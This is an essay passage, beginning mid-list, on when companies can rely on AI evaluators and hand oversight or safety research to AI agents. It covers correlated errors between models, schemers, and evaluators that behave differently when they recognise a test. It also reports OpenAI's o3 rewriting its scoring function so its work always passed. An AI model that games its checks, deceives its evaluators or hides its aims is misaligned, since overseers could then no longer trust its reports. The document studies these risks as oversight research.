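4. The evaluator behaves the same when nobody is checking.
5. Its errors are sufficiently independent of the errors of the evaluated system and of any other AI that checks it.

If all five are true, the company is justified in relying on the evaluator's judgments without reviewing them one by one. An error rate measured in testing applies to ordinary use only if the cases and the evaluator's behaviour stay the same. Independence matters because an evaluator that shares a blind spot with the coding agent will miss the mistakes the agent tends to make.

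### More judgments than reviewers

Human reviewers can't read everything. Hall and Thompson report that METR's investigators repeatedly asked OpenAI to raise the limit on how much text their AI analysts could process, and that it rose from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. A person would need about ten working years to read 400 million tokens.

But a shortage of reviewers doesn't make the evaluator more reliable, and the company could run fewer tests or postpone the decision until people have read more.

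Someone who favors deferring to the evaluator can reply that nobody would read most of these transcripts without AI. An engineer with time for 100 of the 1,000 transcripts would come across about 5 of the 50 that contain cheating, while the evaluator would flag about 46. This is a good reason to run the evaluator. It is a weaker reason to trust the transcripts it clears, because without the evaluator the company would at least know that 900 transcripts were unread.

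### How low the error rate has to be

The evidence for a low error rate is strongest for common and fairly visible misconduct, such as reward hacking, which the best auditors now catch nearly every time. Even then, a low average error rate can be misleading if some mistakes do far more harm than others.

Suppose a company has 1,000 problems. If the evaluator misses them, 990 minor ones take an hour each to repair and 10 serious ones take 1,000 hours each. An evaluator that misses 10% of the minor problems and none of the serious ones leaves the company with 99 hours of repairs. One that misses 1% of the minor problems and half of the serious ones leaves about 5,010 hours, although its overall miss rate is only 1.5%, compared with 9.9% for the first.

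The company can deal with this by weighing mistakes instead of counting them. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) adds up the harm from each wrong decision, so one serious mistake can outweigh hundreds of trivial ones. But a company usually has very few serious cases to test on, so its estimates are least certain for the mistakes that matter most.

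### Test cases and real cases

If people can check the judgments, the company can test the evaluator realistically on cases from the evaluator's recent work and retest it after any change that might cause drift. This works reasonably well for the evaluator in the coding case, because an engineer can establish whether a coding agent edited a test.

Even so, the cases people can label with confidence tend to be the easy ones. In one of Hall and Thompson's transcripts, OpenAI's o3 model rewrote the function that scored its work so that its work always passed, and wrote in its reasoning that the scorer would accept every submission. Every AI auditor caught this. A test made up of such cases would be weak evidence that an auditor can catch an agent that cheats less openly.

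The problem is worse for judgments that people can hardly check, such as whether a long research project reached a sound conclusion. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* points out that checking several years of work in some fields could take people years, or at least many months. It suggests testing AI systems on similar problems that people understand better. For example, a developer could remove a well-studied field such as string theory from an AI's training data and see whether the AI makes sensible progress in it. Researchers could also ask an AI to reproduce their organisations' unpublished findings.

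Another suggestion is to measure the effect of worse supervision. A company could train one evaluator on the verdicts of hurried reviewers and then test it against a careful team. If it does much worse by the careful team's standard than by the hurried reviewers', it has partly learned to satisfy hurried reviewers. In that case, an evaluator trained on the careful team's verdicts might also have learned that team's mistakes. By repeating this at several levels of care, the company could estimate how much the quality of supervision matters, but it would still have to extrapolate to cases that even its best reviewers can't judge.

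### Behaviour when nobody checks

A model in a fixed configuration responds only to the text it receives, so it can't treat a test transcript differently from an identical real one except by chance. This is the best reason to expect the model to behave in use as it did in testing, but test cases rarely look exactly like real ones. They may be shorter or tidier, or contain far more misconduct.

An evaluator can react to such differences without being dishonest. Lijo's AI reviewer, for example, mostly stopped looking for errors when its instructions gave the error rate as 3%. Redwood Research also expects that an AI might behave differently simply because it is obviously being tested.

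A dishonest evaluator, one that knowingly gives false verdicts, would be a harder problem. Training might have given it aims of its own, or somebody might have tampered with that training. AI safety researchers call an AI that hides such aims behind good behaviour a schemer. If the evaluator can tell tests from real use, a clean record is weak evidence against scheming, because a schemer would produce one too.

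Suppose that, before testing, there is a 10% chance that the evaluator is dishonest and would deliberately clear 5% of the bad transcripts it believes are real. The engineer gives it 60 bad transcripts with known answers, and it flags them all. For simplicity, assume that an honest evaluator would flag every bad transcript.

| Share of tests a dishonest evaluator recognises | Its chance of a clean record | Chance that the evaluator is dishonest, given a clean record |
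|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 74% | 7.6% |
| All | 100% | 10% |

The clean record is reassuring if the evaluator recognises none of the tests. If it recognises 90% of them, the engineer needs about 600 test cases to learn what she could have learned from 60 unrecognised ones. If it recognises all of them, she learns nothing, however many she uses.

Checks on real work avoid part of this problem. The engineer can pick verdicts at random after the evaluator has given them, so the cases are ordinary work with no signs of a test. These checks depend on her ability to recognise a wrong verdict, and random samples usually miss rare problems. But the checks are still better evidence of how the evaluator behaves when unchecked than a higher score on the original test.

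Developers can also use a detector to look for signs of dishonesty in a model's reasoning or internal activity. They would first have to show that the detector works on models known to be dishonest, and then give a reason to expect it to work on the evaluator. As with graders that see the chain of thought, training a model not to trigger the detector may only teach it to conceal its dishonesty. It's safer to use the detector to choose between models trained in different ways, although doing this many times would eventually make the detector less reliable too.

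None of this evidence is conclusive yet. Redwood Research mostly sets aside scheming and behaviour that changes under test, because its proposals for testing assume that developers have dealt with both separately. Until developers have done so, a company shouldn't let an evaluator make decisions alone if a dishonest evaluator could do irreversible harm.

### When two evaluators miss the same thing

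A company might use a second AI evaluator to catch what the first one misses. If each misses 10% of problems and their mistakes are independent, both miss only 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If their mistakes are correlated, the share is

both miss = m² + ρm(1 − m)

where m is each evaluator's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. Out of 1,000 problems, 55 would get past both evaluators instead of 10.

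Adding more evaluators may hardly help. The figure of 5.5% could arise because no evaluator of this kind can detect about 5.3% of problems, and each evaluator misses 5% of the rest at random. A third evaluator would then lower the share that they all miss to about 5.3%, and adding more would barely lower it further.

An evaluator is also worse at judging systems like itself because it makes similar mistakes. Suppose a coding agent and its evaluator each misunderstand 20% of tasks. If their mistakes are independent, the evaluator misunderstands 20% of the tasks the agent misunderstood. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, it misunderstands 60% of them.

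### Evidence that models make similar mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap. Simple agreement would exaggerate the overlap, since two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Their measure, CAPA, corrects for this with the same formula as kappa but defines observed agreement and chance agreement differently.

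Observed agreement is how often two models would choose the same answer if each chose according to the probabilities it gives the options, so two models that make different mistakes count as disagreeing. Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree. If two models each get 60% of ten-option questions right, chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.4²/9, or about 38%. If their observed agreement is 60%, their CAPA is about 0.36.

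Nine AI judges marked free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without seeing the correct answers. The models answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, and the researchers used those answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge.

The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The average correlation between similarity and marks was 0.84. Accuracy explained part of this correlation, because more accurate models also tended to resemble the judges more. After a correction for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and remained statistically significant for every judge. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had done worse on the multiple-choice questions (41% against 51%).

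Earlier research had found that AI judges favour their own answers (self-preference). A company can avoid this by having another model do the judging. But Goel and colleagues found that judges also favour models similar to themselves, even across model families, so buying the judge from another developer may not be enough.

They also compared 130 models and found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike, even when the models came from different developers. Two excellent evaluators may therefore catch fewer errors together than their individual miss rates suggest.

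The study has important limits. It shows only a correlation, because the researchers couldn't make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its abilities. It measured similarity on multiple-choice questions, which are unlike transcripts of an agent's conduct. All nine judges were open models that newer systems have since overtaken. The effect of similarity was generally weaker for the larger judges, so it may be smaller for today's best models. But if capable models keep growing more alike, even a weaker preference for similar models could affect many judgments.

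Some more recent evidence of shared mistakes comes from the experiment in which three AI judges repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors. In the Hugging Face investigation, a second AI analyst made the first one's charitable account even more charitable. Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether a model can fairly audit another model from the same company, but they treat the question as open.

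An evaluator can resemble the system it evaluates in some ways and still catch its mistakes. It may have better information, such as the original tests, and recognising a wrong solution is often easier than finding a right one. A company can also add a different kind of check, such as a short program that compares the test files before and after the agent's work. This program will detect a deleted test however reasonable the agent's explanation sounds.

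A weaker model could be useful as a second checker if it makes different mistakes from the stronger one. When Goel and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, the strong models improved more when the two made less similar errors. That experiment tested training, so it is only indirect evidence about evaluation. A company can get direct evidence by running both evaluators on the same cases with known answers and counting the problems that both miss.

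### Handing safety work to AI agents

The most ambitious form of deference would let AI agents take over the research that makes later AI systems safe, including deciding whether a new system is safe enough to build or use. The case for this handover rests on comparing the agents with the people they would replace, who also make mistakes, leak secrets and stop paying attention to alarms. Once agents complete thousands of research tasks a day, a person who approves their work may have little influence on whether it is safe.

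On this view, a handover makes a project safer if the agents are more capable than the people they replace and more trustworthy. Trustworthy here means that the agents are about as safe in use as they appear to be in tests. Developers could judge the agents' capability by working with them for months, or by removing recent research from their training data and seeing whether they rediscover it. There are four main arguments for trusting them:

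- The agents' aims are close enough to the developers' aims, and the agents will keep them that way.
- The agents monitor one another so closely that several would have to misbehave at the same time to cause serious harm.
- While people still supervised them, the agents did so much research on whether to hand over that further human work would add little.
- The agents have incentives to behave well, much as employees do.

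The developers can't test the agents on years of research before delegating that much work to them. The proposed solution is for agents that are safe at the start to test slightly more capable successors, which later test their own successors, so that no generation faces work very different from what it was tested on. Small errors could still build up. Supporters hope that each generation would correct them before they grew, but nobody has shown that a series of AI systems would do this.

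The argument also depends on the agents failing in different ways. If they are all copies of one model, one persuasive but mistaken idea could change them all, whereas a person might have noticed the mistake. The agents' failures therefore must be no more correlated with each other than with those of human overseers. The findings of Goel and colleagues suggest that this condition is hard to meet.

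Critics object that people who can't tell good safety arguments from bad ones can't train an AI to produce good ones, because training would reward whatever those people found persuasive. Supporters reply that developers could instead train agents to revise their views as the best researchers do when they get new evidence. This helps if good reasoning is easier to recognise than a correct conclusion, but not if an agent has learned to imitate good reasoning while pursuing other goals. The case for a handover therefore depends heavily on detecting dishonesty.

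### Deferring because the alternatives are worse

Redwood Research also expects developers to hand over more and more decisions, but it warns that rushing this poses huge risks. It would rather gain more time for safety work. If developers have to defer, it recommends using AI systems only slightly more capable than the work requires, because less capable systems are easier to check and less likely to be schemers.

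Deference can also be partial. A developer might rely fully on AI for one task, check its work on another and leave a third to people. Redwood Research expects partial deference to become important well before anyone defers to AI on everything. Relying on an evaluator to clear transcripts for one coding agent is a modest example.

When a developer should fully defer to AI systems depends on its other options. Another month of human preparation might make the handover safer, but it would leave the AI systems one month less to deal with outside threats, such as a reckless competitor. Redwood Research thinks that in a desperate enough situation, it could make sense to defer even to systems that are probably scheming.

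A decision to defer is therefore not always evidence that the AI is reliable, because the alternative may have been worse. An ordinary company can rarely use this justification, because it can usually hire another reviewer or postpone a launch if it doubts its evaluator.

Redwood Research also says it is very uncertain about how to estimate the chance that deference would go well. It guesses that AI systems with a good start would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks if they had about a month's lead over those threats. No test results support this guess, which is about systems that don't exist yet.

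### Delegating to an agent with different aims

People often delegate to someone whose aims differ from their own. An investor may pay a financial adviser higher fees than she would like because the adviser's knowledge is worth more to her than the fees. Herrmann and colleagues work out when it is rational to delegate to an AI in this way, assuming that the person and the AI each choose whatever has the highest expected value to them. The answer depends on how accurate the AI's beliefs are, how closely its values match the person's, and which decisions it has access to (its reach).

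Delegating every possible decision requires extreme trust. Even if the agent has the same values, the person must defer completely to its expectations. For any quantity X and any threshold t,

E[X | the agent expects X to be at least t] ≥ t

If she learns that the agent expects a plan to be worth at least 10, for example, she must expect it to be worth at least 10 too. If the agent's values might differ from hers, under some further assumptions she must also agree with its preferences once she knows its beliefs and values. This amounts to near-perfect alignment.

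Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. In one example, Alice faces one of three boxes at random and Bob faces one of five, including two good ones that Alice can't reach. Each opens the box unless its expected payoff is negative. Alice averages about 0.67 and Bob 1.9, although they have the same beliefs and values. If Bob kept 1 for himself each time, his interests would conflict with hers, but she would still average 0.9 by delegating.

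Another of the paper's examples doesn't support its conclusion. An adviser with a different attitude to risk charges Alice $50 to decide whether to open a box for her, and by the paper's scoring method she should hire him. But she would lose about $27 on average by hiring him and nothing by leaving the box shut. The method is wrong here because it adds his fee to the losses he avoids and then credits him with avoiding the total. The paper's general point still holds, since he would be worth hiring for $5.

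An AI evaluator's main advantage is often that it can review far more work than a person can. Suppose the evaluator in the coding case is too lenient towards the coding agent and catches only 60% of the cheating. In a week with 50 cheating transcripts among 1,000, it would still find 30. An engineer who could read only 100 transcripts would find about 5. The company could sensibly use this evaluator to look for cheating, but not to certify that the agent is honest.

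The calculation depends on probabilities for how accurate and how well aligned the evaluator is, and a company has to get these largely from tests. If the evaluator behaves well only in tests, the calculation will wrongly favour delegation.

### Where the three arguments differ

The result on delegating every decision does not by itself rule out handing all safety research to AI agents, because the two arguments use different standards. The theorem requires that delegating be at least as good for every possible decision, while the case for a handover requires only that the agents do better overall than the people they replace. Agents could meet that second standard even if they made some decisions worse than a person would.

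The disagreement about agents with bad aims is clearer. Supporters of a handover hope such agents could keep one another in check, at least for a while. Redwood Research doubts that methods based mostly on control would work for full deference, because the agents would be doing crucial work that nobody could check. This doubt seems justified, especially if the checking agents share the faults of the agents they check.

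The three arguments also rely on the five premises to different degrees:

| Premise | Case for a handover | Redwood Research | Herrmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can't review everything | Needed, since human approval has become a formality | Needed, with time pressure as a further reason | Not needed, since delegation can pay even if the person could decide herself |
| The error rate is low enough | The agents must do better than the people they replace | Deferring must be better than the available alternatives | The expected result must be better for this kind of decision |
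| Tests resemble real work | Small steps keep the difference manageable | Needed, and hard to achieve for work people can't check | Needed to estimate which decisions will arise and how well the agent will make them |
| Behaviour stays the same when unchecked | Essential to the main argument | Mostly assumed, as a separate problem | Needed for reliable estimates of the agent's behaviour |
| Errors are independent | Needed among the agents | Needed to keep faults from spreading between agents | Not addressed, since the model has one agent |

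Herrmann and colleagues' work is most useful to a company with a narrow task. The company only has to show that relying on its evaluator for this task gives better results than not doing so, not that the evaluator is safe to trust with everything. But it still needs honest evidence of how the evaluator behaves in use, which the mathematics can't provide.

### The comparison with human evaluators

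People would fail a strict version of the five premises too. A bank doesn't recheck every decision its loan officers make, although some are wrong. Even very experienced radiologists accepted many false suggestions from what they thought was an AI. Goel and colleagues cite research in which recruiters favoured applicants with skills like their own, much as the AI judges favour models similar to themselves. Exam boards hide scripts with known marks among the real ones partly because a marker who recognised a test might be more careful than usual.

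An AI evaluator doesn't have to be perfect to deserve some deference. If it makes fewer serious mistakes than the person who would otherwise do the job, it would be odd to reject it just because it makes some.

AI evaluators compare less favourably with human reviewers on shared errors. A new way of cheating will probably fool only some of a company's human reviewers, but it may fool every copy of its AI evaluator.

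Companies also know much more about how people behave when nobody is watching than about how AI systems do. Redwood Research points out that a trial period works fairly well for judging human employees, but that people have much less experience with how AI systems' abilities and habits vary.

AI evaluators are easier to test than people in one way. A company can rerun the same evaluator and change one detail each time, such as whether its instructions mention an audit. If the verdicts change, the company learns that the detail affects them, which it could hardly establish about a person. If the verdicts stay the same, the evaluator may still respond to some other sign of a test that nobody thought to vary.
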